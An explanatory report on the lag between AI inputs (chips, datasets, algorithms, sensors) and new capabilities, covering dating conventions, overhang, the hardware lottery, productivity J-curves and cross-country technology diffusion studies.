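# How long AI capabilities lag behind the inputs they depend on, and how much warning that gives

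## What counts as an input, a capability and a lag

Every AI system depends on things made earlier, such as chips, sensors, datasets, software tools and mathematical methods. Some of these exist for years before anyone uses them to get a computer to do something new, and more years can pass before the new ability is used in ordinary work. When a new chip or dataset appears, a regulator drafting a rule or a hospital deciding whom to train would like to know how soon it will make something new possible, and who could notice in time to prepare.

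To measure the lag, one has to pick two dates and count the years between them. Researchers have rarely picked the same two dates, so their estimates differ even where they agree about what happened.

### Networks, training and tests

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers representing a picture, a sound or a text through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a parameter, or weight. Programmers don't set the parameters by hand. Instead, developers train the network by running examples through it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters a little after each mistake so that later outputs come closer to the right ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an image model, the first layers may end up detecting edges and simple shapes, and the deeper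 ones faces or whole objects.

The examples make up the dataset. Sometimes people have to attach the right answer to each one, which is slow and costly. Developers train language models mostly on plain text, where the right answer is whatever comes next. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) shows how much datasets vary in size. Claude Shannon's 1950 mechanical mouse, which could remember its way through a maze, had 40 data points, one for each wall. OpenAI trained its 2023 language model, GPT-4, on almost 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

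Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. The largest training run in Our World in Data's figures, as of January 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One high-end graphics card running at full speed would need about 45,000 years to do that many, so developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in parallel for weeks or months. Many of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for computer graphics.

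A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. For example, it might consist of a thousand photographs, with each system scored on the share it identifies correctly. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### Inputs and capabilities

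In this report, an input is something a capability needs in order to exist. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and compute) and adds that all three need skilled people. It does not list sensors separately, but some tasks need sensors before anyone can collect the data, as medical scans need scanners.

A capability is a task that an AI system can do at a stated level of performance. The level makes it possible to say when the capability arrived. "Recognising speech" could be dated to almost any decade, but "transcribing telephone calls with fewer than one word in ten wrong" can be dated to the year a system first did it. The definition also has to state the conditions, because a system that transcribes clear recordings well may fail in a noisy kitchen.

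Most capabilities need several inputs at once, and these arrive at different times. Until the last-arriving input is available, the others accumulate unused. This unused stock is an overhang, and it allows a fast jump in capability once the missing input arrives. A lag is the time between two named dates, so its length depends on which input is used as the starting point. The same capability may have a lag of decades measured from its oldest input and months measured from its last-arriving one.

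### Six dates

The earliest date that matters is when the input first exists, perhaps as a single instrument in one laboratory. The next is when it becomes affordable and usable. A chip that costs as much as a house, or that only its designers know how to program, is out of reach for most people who might find a use for it. This change seldom happens in a single year, so dating it requires choosing a price and a level of skill as thresholds.

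The demonstration comes next. It is the first public showing that a system can do the task, usually in a test or a paper. Its date is the easiest to find because papers are dated. But companies use some systems internally that outsiders know little about, so a system may have been able to do the task for some time before the demonstration.

A system that has done a task once may not do it dependably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) splits the reliability of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as changing code or managing a database, into four parts. Consistency means that repeated runs give the same behaviour. Robustness means that the behaviour holds up under small changes in conditions. Predictability means that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Safety means that there is a limit to how bad failures get. A good average score doesn't guarantee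 any of the four. If an agent succeeds nine times in ten but its user can't tell which run will fail, the user has to check every run.

Deployment is regular use of the capability by people outside the group that built it. Many writers instead use the word for the moment a product becomes available, which gives an earlier date. The last date is when the capability becomes widespread, which again depends on a stated threshold. The six dates don't always fall in this order. For example, companies have sold chatbots well before the chatbots were reliable.

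An invented history shows how much hangs on the choice of dates. The capability is finding hidden rot in apples on a packing line.

| Date | What happens in the invented case | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Input exists | An instrument maker sells the first sensor that detects rot under the skin, at the price of a house | 2000 |
| Affordable and usable | The sensor costs a few hundred dollars, and free software reads its signal | 2005 |
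| Demonstrated | A university group publishes a neural network that finds 95 of the 100 rotten apples in a test batch | 2008 |
| Reliable | The system copes with wet fruit, unfamiliar varieties and a whole season's dust | 2012 |
| Deployed | Packing houses run it every day | 2014 |
| Widespread | A fifth of the packing houses that will ever use it have it | 2020 |

The length of the lag depends on which two dates are compared. Counting from 2005 to 2008 shows how fast laboratories exploit the tools within their reach, and gives 3 years. Counting from the sensor's first sale in 2000 to 2008 gives 8 years, and counting from 2000 to 2020, when the sensor changed the fruit trade, gives 20. All three are correct answers to different questions. Six dates make fifteen possible pairs, and different pairs can give the same figure. The capability also took 8 years to go from reliable to widespread,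 but that period doesn't measure how quickly anything was invented.

Something similar has happened in medicine, where people often repeat that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on lags in health research and could compare few of them. Three estimates came to 17 years, each for a different lag. One ran from original research to implementation, one traced advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of cited papers, and one gave 17 years as the upper limit from a drug's discovery to its sale. Morris and colleagues suggest that the estimates may match because citation indexes and memories reach back only so far, which would limit the length of any lag that a researcher can measure. The estimate that ended in implementation was also a sum of results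 from separate studies of separate phases, and allowing for the spread in just one of those phases raises the total to as much as 23 years.

Energy researchers have the same difficulty deciding when to start and stop counting. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, dated the progress of 13 technologies, from the car to the lithium-ion battery, and found no agreed quantitative definition of invention, market introduction or widespread use. In solar power, for example, physicists established in the late 1870s that light on selenium produces a current, but Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell only in 1954. Gross and colleagues start counting at the first laboratory test of a prototype, which for solar power means 1954. Starting from the physics would add about 75 years. The thresholds they collected for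 widespread use included a quarter of the world's energy supply and between 15% and 50% of potential adopters. They chose 20% of a technology's peak use and acknowledged that no figure is the right one.

As in the apple-sorting case, nobody can apply their threshold until the peak has passed. For technologies still growing, Gross and colleagues used today's level in place of the peak. A technology reaches a fifth of today's level before it reaches a fifth of a higher future peak, so the method tends to make young technologies look faster than they are.

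Comparisons between technologies also need to line them up at the same stage, or they may compare one technology's early years with another's later ones. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) does this for AI, the personal computer, the internet and electricity, so that "year five" means year five of each.

### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University have given the best-known account of these stages for AI. They use it to argue that diffusion is slow, but the stages can be accepted without that argument. Invention is the development of new methods that improve what AI can do, such as a new way of training models. Innovation turns the methods into products that people can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use one. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require firms,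 laws and habits to change. Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review recent work, gives an example from law. The next version of a large language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool in large numbers.

Even people who know the scheme well use its labels slightly differently. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, uses "diffusion" for both early adoption and later adaptation. Talking to the publisher Tim O'Reilly, he used "diffusion" for early users working out what a product is good for, and "adaptation" for the slower changes in industries and laws. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* uses "diffusion" only for those slower changes. A claim that diffusion takes a certain number of years may therefore refer to early adoption, later adaptation, or both.

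Of the six dates, demonstration belongs to invention. Reliability falls mostly under innovation; Narayanan told O'Reilly that developers are still working out how to fit an unreliable technology into software, which people expect to behave the same way every time. Adoption begins with deployment, and widespread use comes at some point during diffusion. The two earliest dates, when an input exists and when it becomes affordable, come before invention, the first stage. But the input may already have gone through all four stages itself. Phone cameras were a mass-market product before researchers could count on millions of people to take the pictures that went into their datasets.

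"Deployment is not diffusion", Narayanan and Kapoor write in a guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, using "deployment" loosely to mean availability. This distinction affects every later count in this report. A company can make a new ability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but how many use it, for how long and for what are separate questions. Much of the disagreement over whether AI is spreading fast comes from this distinction, so people can accept the same numbers and still disagree about the speed. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), those who expect slow diffusion reject user sign-ups as the measure and look for deep integration into the economy.

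### What could count as evidence

Narayanan pairs each stage with a measure. Benchmarks track methods, and uplift studies test products by comparing people who work with a tool to people who work without it. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators such as productivity show whether whole industries have adapted. A good result on one measure can mislead about the next stage. Narayanan observes that AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job "isn't to answer bar exam questions all day". Surveys can mislead too. In an American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, most doctors reported using AI, but that total counted transcribing dictated notes together with asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

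Researchers can study completed lags by collecting dates for many technologies. A common measure is the adoption lag, the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a given country. Such data can show how long lags usually are and how far the exceptions differ, but the choice of technologies can bias the results. Gross and colleagues deliberately picked technologies that had succeeded, partly because those have good data. The historian David Edgerton (2008) sees the same bias in the whole subject, complaining in *Invention* that there are histories of only some of the inventions that later did well. An input that led nowhere has no lag to measure, so an average over successes doesn't show how often a new chip or dataset leads to anything.

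A case history follows one capability in detail, showing the order in which its inputs arrived and what delayed people in between. It can suggest causes that a table of dates would leave out, but it cannot show that the case was typical. Its writer also knows the outcome, which makes it tempting to single out one input in hindsight as the missing piece.

Experiments can test such a story. In an ablation, researchers remove or shrink one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. If accuracy falls sharply with a smaller dataset but barely changes with an older algorithm, the dataset mattered more, at least for that system and that test. The result is a difference in accuracy, so it doesn't show how long people would have taken to think of collecting the data or to find the money for it.

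Whether anyone could have foreseen a capability is a separate question, and the best evidence on it is the forecasts people wrote down beforehand. Those forecasts are also evidence about warning time, which is the time between recognising a signal that a capability is coming and the capability being in use. In the apple-sorting case, an agriculture ministry that recognised in 2005 what cheap sensors meant would have had nine years before the packing houses switched over, or six if it had waited for the published paper.

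## Theory: why a capability arrives later than its inputs

Suppose a railway wants a system that finds cracked rails from a moving train. It needs an algorithm that can learn to recognise cracks, a sensor that can see into steel at speed, and a dataset of recordings on which inspectors have marked the real cracks. If the system can't work without all three, nobody can demonstrate it before the last of them arrives, and engineers then need some time to put them together. In symbols:

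T = max(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) + d

Here T is the date of the demonstration, each a is the date one input arrives, "max" picks the latest of those dates, and d is the time needed to combine the inputs.

If the algorithm arrives in year 0, the sensor in year 12 and the dataset in year 15, and combining them takes 3 years, the demonstration comes in year 18. The lag is 18 years from the algorithm, 6 from the sensor and 3 from the dataset. The last input to arrive always has the shortest lag, which equals d, the time taken to combine the inputs.

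In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher then at Google, applies the same logic to the history of computing. She calls it the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. The principle is that an effort fails if any one of the many things it needs goes wrong.

Under this formula, finishing one input early may bring the capability forward by less than the time saved, or not at all. Finishing the sensor four years early changes nothing if the dataset still arrives in year 15. Finishing the dataset five years early, in year 10, brings the demonstration forward by only three years, because the sensor then arrives last.

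A capability that needs many inputs also tends to come late, but it seldom waits long for the last one alone. If each input is equally likely to arrive at any time in a 20-year period, independently of the others, the last one arrives on average after 10 years with one input, 15 years with three and 18 years with nine. (The general expression is 20n/(n + 1) for n inputs.) The average gap between the last two arrivals shrinks from 5 years with three inputs to 2 years with nine.

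### Price

The sensor that arrived in year 12 could have been on sale earlier at a price too high for railways. If its maker first sold it in year 4 for $80,000, railways will pay no more than $5,000, and the price halves every two years, then the price takes four halvings, or eight years, to fall far enough. In general, the wait is the halving time multiplied by log₂(starting price ÷ acceptable price).

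Misjudging what users will pay has a limited effect on this estimate. If railways would pay no more than $2,500, the wait grows by one halving, to ten years. An error in the speed of the price fall matters more because it affects every halving. If the price halves every three years, the sensor takes twelve years to become affordable. These speeds do change, as the economic historian Paul David's figures for the real price of electric power in the United States show in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Between 1892 and 1902 the price fell by 1.3% a year, a rate at which it would have taken about 53 years to halve. Over the following decade it fell by 6.8% a year and halved in about ten years.

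An input also arrives at different times for different users. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history of electric power in American factories, describes an 1891 lecture in which Louis Bell compared the costs of electricity and steam. Electricity was usually cheaper for workshops that needed little power, because small steam engines wasted fuel, but steam was still cheaper for plants that used a lot of power.

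The threshold depends on what the new technology can do as well as on the cheapest alternative. Printers and clothing makers were among the first to buy electric motors, partly because they valued clean, steady power. *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines* makes the general point that where steam was established, electricity could hardly compete on energy cost, and had a chance only where it could do something steam could not easily do.

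### Where the formula breaks

The formula assumes that more of one input can't make up for a shortage of another. Chess is a counterexample, because a great deal of hardware made up for a weaker algorithm. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish reaches the same playing strength on a desktop processor from 1994.

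When inputs can substitute for each other, the amount required of one depends on how much the others have improved, so no input needs to have its own arrival date. Suppose a capability requires a 1,000-fold improvement over existing systems, and hardware improves tenfold every 5 years while software improves tenfold every 10. Hardware alone would take 15 years. Together they take 10, because by then hardware has improved 100-fold and software tenfold, and neither was the last to arrive. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the extreme case, in which software improves itself with no new hardware.

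Spending more can also bring a capability sooner. A railway willing to pay $80,000 for each sensor, which few others would pay, could start in year 4 instead of year 12.

Demand can also bring an input forward. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises language researchers to write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, partly because this helps to create a market for them. Conversely, the research group AI Impacts argues in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* that a pause in AI development would slow progress in chips, since AI is a major market for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. The effect is stronger when the buyer accounts for more of the market. Builders of record-breaking cars have used jet engines, but they buy too few to affect how fast jet engines improve.

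Once inputs influence each other, shifting one date shifts others. The railway's dataset consists of recordings from the sensor, so a sensor in year 8 could lead to a dataset in year 11 and a demonstration in year 14. When the dates were treated as fixed, the formula predicted that an earlier sensor would make no difference.

Hardware may also be the reason an algorithm exists. People are more likely to look for methods they can run, and to notice when one works. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough to build it. Hooker recounts that others rediscovered ideas such as the stored program about a century later, when they had the tools to show that the ideas worked. Hooker also counts three separate inventions of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a neural network's parameters, in 1963,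 1976 and 1988. It is unclear which of these dates should go into the formula.

This makes it risky to infer causes from a timeline. If a chip appears in year 10, an algorithm in year 12 and a demonstration in year 13, the wait for the algorithm looks like what delayed the demonstration. But if somebody found the algorithm only because they had the chip to experiment on, an earlier chip would have made both the algorithm and the demonstration arrive sooner.

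### Overhang

While one input is missing, the others usually keep improving. Suppose the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, and a capability still needs an algorithm. If researchers find the algorithm in year 4, a dollar buys four times as much compute as in year 0, but if they find it in year 14, a dollar buys 128 times as much. The later discovery produces a larger jump in capability, and a quicker one, because the chips are already on sale or in data centres.

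The jump can be in the number of systems as well as their quality. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody writes the software for the first one. Many such systems would then probably follow soon after the first. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first systems are likely to be costly and rare.

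Overhang is hard to measure in advance. That 1994 desktop processor was capable of world-champion chess, but this became clear only after programmers had written much better chess software. *Measuring hardware overhang* also finds that chess programs built on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines, so the size of an overhang depends on which algorithm eventually arrives. People also understand the term differently. When a participant in *taboo compute overhang*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, asked some friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, a much narrower claim than the one made here.

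To see whether overhang happens, AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external, such as a war or a ban, had stopped a technology while its inputs kept improving. It found no good example of a technology catching up rapidly afterwards. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 as industry turned to the war. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and speeds then climbed very fast for two years, though not quite back to the earlier trend. AI Impacts suggests that somebody might have built such a car sooner if the record had mattered more.

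That search is mainly relevant to what would happen after a ban. A ban may scare off investors and skilled people, and governments rarely lift one completely. When the missing input is technical, nobody has been barred from working on it, and AI Impacts did find a case of this kind that fits the theory. Most new generations of optical cable needed one significant design change, but the fourth needed three at once. It came later than the others and brought faster growth.

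Some people have cited overhang as a reason to move fast. They argue that if AI companies always use most of the available hardware, unused hardware can't pile up, and society changes gradually. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this argument in 2023. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, replies that training a model may take far more hardware than running it. If so, the end of training would free enough chips to run many copies of the model, however fast the company had moved. The page adds that Altman went on to build much more computing hardware, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to keep the stock small.

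### The hardware lottery

An input, such as a chip, can exist but be wrong for the job. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, regardless of whether it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled them badly because training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which an ordinary processor has to fetch from memory through a single narrow channel. Some laboratories built special machines, but several of these, including the Connection Machine of 1985, favoured logic programming, which suited a rival approach to AI in which people write rules for the computer to follow. LISP and Prolog, the favourite programming languages in AI, also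 suited the rule-based approach. Hooker doubts that its long popularity can be separated from how well it fitted these machines and languages.

Specialised chips could cause the same problem again, this time favouring different methods. A new generation of chips costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, by the estimate Hooker cites, so manufacturers design for methods that already have paying customers. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips optimised for transformers, the networks behind most language models, may draw effort away from text diffusion, a different way of generating text. It also points out that the lottery speeds up research on methods that suit the chips.

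The relevant date in the formula is when a chip that fits the idea arrives, which may be decades after the first chip of any kind. If that chip never arrives, there is no lag to measure, which makes Hooker's argument difficult to test. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Capsule networks, for example, might have disappointed on any chip.

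### Why use lags further behind

A railway with a working crack detector still has to decide who acts on the detector's alarms, retrain its inspectors and perhaps rewrite its maintenance schedule. Economists have studied this later delay mainly in general purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity. These technologies are used in most industries, keep improving and lead their users to make further inventions.

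Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) argue in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* that markets exploit such technologies too slowly. A better motor is worth more if manufacturers redesign their factories around it, and a redesign is worth more if motors keep improving. If motor makers and manufacturers only buy and sell at arm's length, each invests "too little, too late", and difficulty forecasting the other's plans can slow both down. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, from *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, the technology affects the economy only after enough compatible inputs exist, and until then output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. The arrival formula applies here too, with skills and factory layouts among the inputs.

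Electric motors are the standard example. Devine describes a steam-powered factory in which one engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop a whole room.

David dates the opening of Edison's first central power stations to 1881, and a factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Owners later adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines, and then unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. They could then abandon the shafts and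 rearrange the factory.

David reports that electric motors supplied well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing at the end of the 1880s, about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and passed 50% only in the 1920s. Devine puts their share at about 78% in 1929. Manufacturing output per hour of work grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards. David found that the surge in productivity in the 1920s was strongly associated with the spread of unit drive. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, say the new style of factory saved on buildings and equipment while raising output per worker.

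David's dates suggest that factories took about 20 years to reorganise around electricity, though people often cite this history as proof that organisations take 40 years to absorb a new technology. The main technical components of a universal electricity supply were in place only around 1902–03, so roughly half of the 40 years was spent waiting for the technology.

Part of the delay before the productivity surge is arithmetic, since David notes that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after half of production has switched to it. If the technology spreads along a symmetrical S-shaped curve, switching is fastest at the halfway point. Average costs keep falling after that, so each further switch saves a larger percentage of the remaining cost. Around 1990, David used the comparison to argue that it was too early to give up on computers, but he warned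 against using it to predict their path, which would depend on choices that companies and governments had yet to make.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics may not show that a technology is working. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity figures. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute this gap to investments that accountants don't record.

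A hypothetical firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of goods a year. It buys new computers, and 10 employees spend a year rewriting procedures and training their colleagues. Sales drop to $9 million while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The firm has gained valuable know-how, but its accounts don't record it as an asset. The next year all 100 employees are back at their usual work, and sales reach $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 22%, which overstates the improvement because some of the gain is a return on the uncounted investment in know-how. Plotted over time, the measurement error dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

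Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden assets from share prices. If investors value firms at more than their recorded assets cost, and the excess grows with the firms' spending on computers, they attribute much of that excess to unrecorded training and procedures. They calculate that total factor productivity in the United States, the part of output that measured labour and capital don't explain, was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. In 2017 the effect of AI was small but growing. The estimates are reliable only if share prices reflect what firms are worth, because a stock market bubble would be counted as hidden assets.

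The early part of a J-curve also looks the same as failure, because productivity stagnates while the technology absorbs money and effort, whether or not its benefits ever arrive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the rival explanation that the promise of recent technology is unfounded, and David accepts that some of the investment in any new technology goes into approaches that don't work. Early productivity figures are therefore a poor guide to whether a technology will succeed or fail.

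### Predictions

If the arrival formula is roughly right, lags counted from the oldest input should be long and vary widely, while lags counted from the last-arriving input should be short. Ablating one input should ruin a system's performance if every input is indispensable, but reduce it only slightly if other inputs can compensate. Capabilities long delayed by one missing technical input should arrive with unusually large jumps. A new tool should spread fastest where it fits into existing work, and slowest where people have to reorganise their work around it.

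A missing input is easy to pick out in hindsight, so a fairer test of the formula is whether anyone identified the input before the capability arrived. This should be easier for something like a sensor, whose falling price people can track, than for an algorithm nobody has thought of. Forecasters should therefore have done better with capabilities that needed cheaper hardware than with those that needed a new idea.

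## Lags counted across many technologies

In 2016, Edge published *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short and much-discussed essay by the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross. He took six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years and worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were when each one happened. The lags were long from old inputs and short from the newest, as the arrival formula predicts.

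| Advance, as Wissner-Gross describes it | Algorithm | Age (years) | Dataset | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994: human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005: Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese into English | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
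| 2011: IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sites | 1 |
| 2014: Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects almost as well as people | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 |
| 2015: Google DeepMind's software matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games | 2 |

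The algorithms' ages total 109 years, an average of 18.2, and the datasets' ages total 16 years, an average of 2.7. Wissner-Gross rounds these averages to about 18 and under 3. He suggests that a shortage of good datasets may have held AI back more than a shortage of algorithms, and that deliberately building datasets might make breakthroughs come ten times faster.

Wissner-Gross calculated the averages correctly, but he dated algorithms by their original version and datasets by their latest. In five of the six rows, the system used a "variant" of the algorithm he dated. GoogLeNet's network design, for example, was new in 2014, so its age could equally be given as 0 years instead of 25. He listed Watson's documents as one year old because IBM had updated them the year before, but they included Wikipedia, which had been online since 2001. Counting from 2001 makes that entry 10 years and raises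 the dataset average to 4.2. Dropping both Watson and Google's translation system, whose text was also newly collected, leaves averages of 18 years for algorithms and 3.75 for datasets. The gap therefore remains when the datasets are treated more strictly, but it would shrink a great deal if the algorithms were dated by the versions the systems used.

The first row also looks wrong. Reading newspaper articles aloud is not spontaneous speech, and researchers at Microsoft did not report matching professional transcribers on telephone conversations until 2016.

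Even if all the dates were exact, the datasets' short lags could show only that data tended to come last. If a team builds a dataset for a project already under way, the lag will be short even if somebody could have built the same dataset ten years earlier. The table also has no column for hardware. Deep Blue ran on chess chips that IBM designed for it, which were newer than the collection of grandmaster games, so hardware would have had the shortest lag in that row.

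Wissner-Gross also predicted that, with the right training data, existing algorithms and hardware might allow machines to complete standardised human exams within a few years. GPT-4 did so in 2023, when it reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. Better data may have been necessary, but OpenAI also used a transformer, a type of network that researchers first described in 2017, and trained it with far more compute than anyone had used in 2016.

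*How small is big enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2025) gives a fuller account of what datasets contributed. It covers open labelled datasets, which anyone can download and which come with the right answers already attached by people. Its main case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Graduate students did most of the labelling around a 2008 summer school in Canada. Souza and colleagues interviewed people involved, surveyed users and analysed 28,393 machine learning papers from 2010 to 2022. Papers that used CIFAR-10 had an especially large early influence on other research, and patents still cite them often.

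Like Hooker, they argue that neural networks weren't practical until suitable hardware existed, and add that open datasets then let researchers turn decades-old ideas into working systems. CIFAR-10 was small enough that a student could test many network designs on a personal computer and then move the best ones to a larger dataset. On this account, the most useful dataset was one that fitted the computers of the time, and a much larger one might have helped fewer people. Citations are weak evidence about lags, though. Researchers may cite papers that use a popular benchmark because the results are easy to compare, which doesn't show how long the field would have waited without the benchmark.

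### Inputs that led nowhere

Like Gross and colleagues, Wissner-Gross counted only successes, which statisticians call selection bias. A second problem, censoring, comes from cases that are unfinished at the time of the count, such as a dataset that will eventually lead to a success but hasn't yet. Both problems tend to remove long lags and leave the short ones in.

Suppose laboratories release ten datasets in the same year, and somebody counts the results ten years later. Four have led to a new capability, after 1, 2, 3 and 6 years, an average of 3 years. The other six have led to nothing so far. In the following decade, three of those six lead to a new capability, after 14, 18 and 20 years, and the last three never do. The average for the seven successes is now just over 9 years. The whole group has no average, because three datasets never lead to a capability, but it took 14 years for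 half of the ten to do so.

Someone counting in year ten can't know those later dates but can still make a better estimate than 3 years. The other six datasets have each gone 10 years without success. Adding those 60 years to the 12 years that the four successes took in total gives 72 years for four successes, or 18 years each. This is a fair estimate of the average lag if a dataset has the same chance of succeeding each year until it does. That assumption is probably too optimistic, since a dataset that has produced nothing in ten years is likely to be a worse prospect than a new one.

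Censoring can also make lags appear to be getting shorter even if they aren't. In a count made in 2015, a dataset from 1995 could have a lag of up to 20 years, but one from 2013 could have a lag of at most two.

### From invention to first use in a country

Economists have counted lags for many more cases than Wissner-Gross did, but they measure a later part of the process. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

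The 45-year lag is an average across countries, many of them poor and far from where the inventor worked. Leading countries may have used a technology from the start, so the average is a weak guide to how soon the United States or China will use a new AI capability.

Good records of when a country first used a technology are rare, so economists infer the date from how use grew later. Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, plotted the amount of a technology in each country, relative to the size of its economy, against time. The curves for different countries have much the same shape but differ in position. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means the country ends up using less of it. Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships lies 131 years to the right of Britain's, while Vietnam's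 curve for personal computers lies only 11 years to the right of the American one.

In a simplified form, the equation behind these curves is:

log(use) = a + bt + c · ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the current year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived in the country. bt is a steady trend, and the economists estimate the constants a, b and c. The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the steepness of the curve shows how long ago the technology arrived.

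With no trend and c equal to 1, use is proportional to the number of years since arrival. It grows by 10% in the year after the tenth anniversary and by 5% in the year after the twentieth. If a machine was invented in 1900, and a country's records of its use begin in 1950 with 10% growth in the first year, the machine must have arrived there in 1940, a lag of 40 years. With 5% growth, it would have arrived in 1930, a lag of 30 years.

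In practice, the economists fit the whole curve and allow for changes in income. But anything else that speeds up growth in the early records, such as a sudden fall in price, can make a technology seem to have arrived later than it did, and so make the lag seem too long.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo applied this method to 31 technologies across 139 countries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The method often failed, and they kept only 57% of their estimates, discarding those that were imprecise or that put a technology's adoption more than ten years before its invention. For second-generation (2G) mobile networks, they kept estimates for 23 of 110 countries.

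The average lag in the retained estimates was 41 years. It ranged from 2 years for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks to 119 years for steam and motor ships. Differences between technologies alone account for 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries alone for 28%. Technology therefore predicts the lag better than country does, and the overall average is a poor guide to any single case.

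According to the study's summary, lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. But the detailed results include only two technologies from after 2000, 3G and 4G mobile networks, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. The estimates for all technologies from 1950 onwards average about 16.5 years, so the 15-year figure may describe that longer period. The estimates for earlier technologies average about 55 years.

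Part of the fall comes from the choice of starting dates. Fink and colleagues added six recent technologies to an older dataset, and the events they treat as inventions come at very different stages.

| Technology | Event that Fink and colleagues treat as the invention | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Bell Laboratories makes a silicon solar cell, 1954 | 56 |
| Electric car | General Motors shows a prototype, 1973 | 37 |
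| Wind power | A reliable multi-megawatt turbine opens in Denmark, 1978 | 23 |
| 2G mobile network | Service starts in Finland, 1991 | 8 |
| 3G mobile network | NTT DoCoMo opens a public service in Japan, 2001 | 7 |
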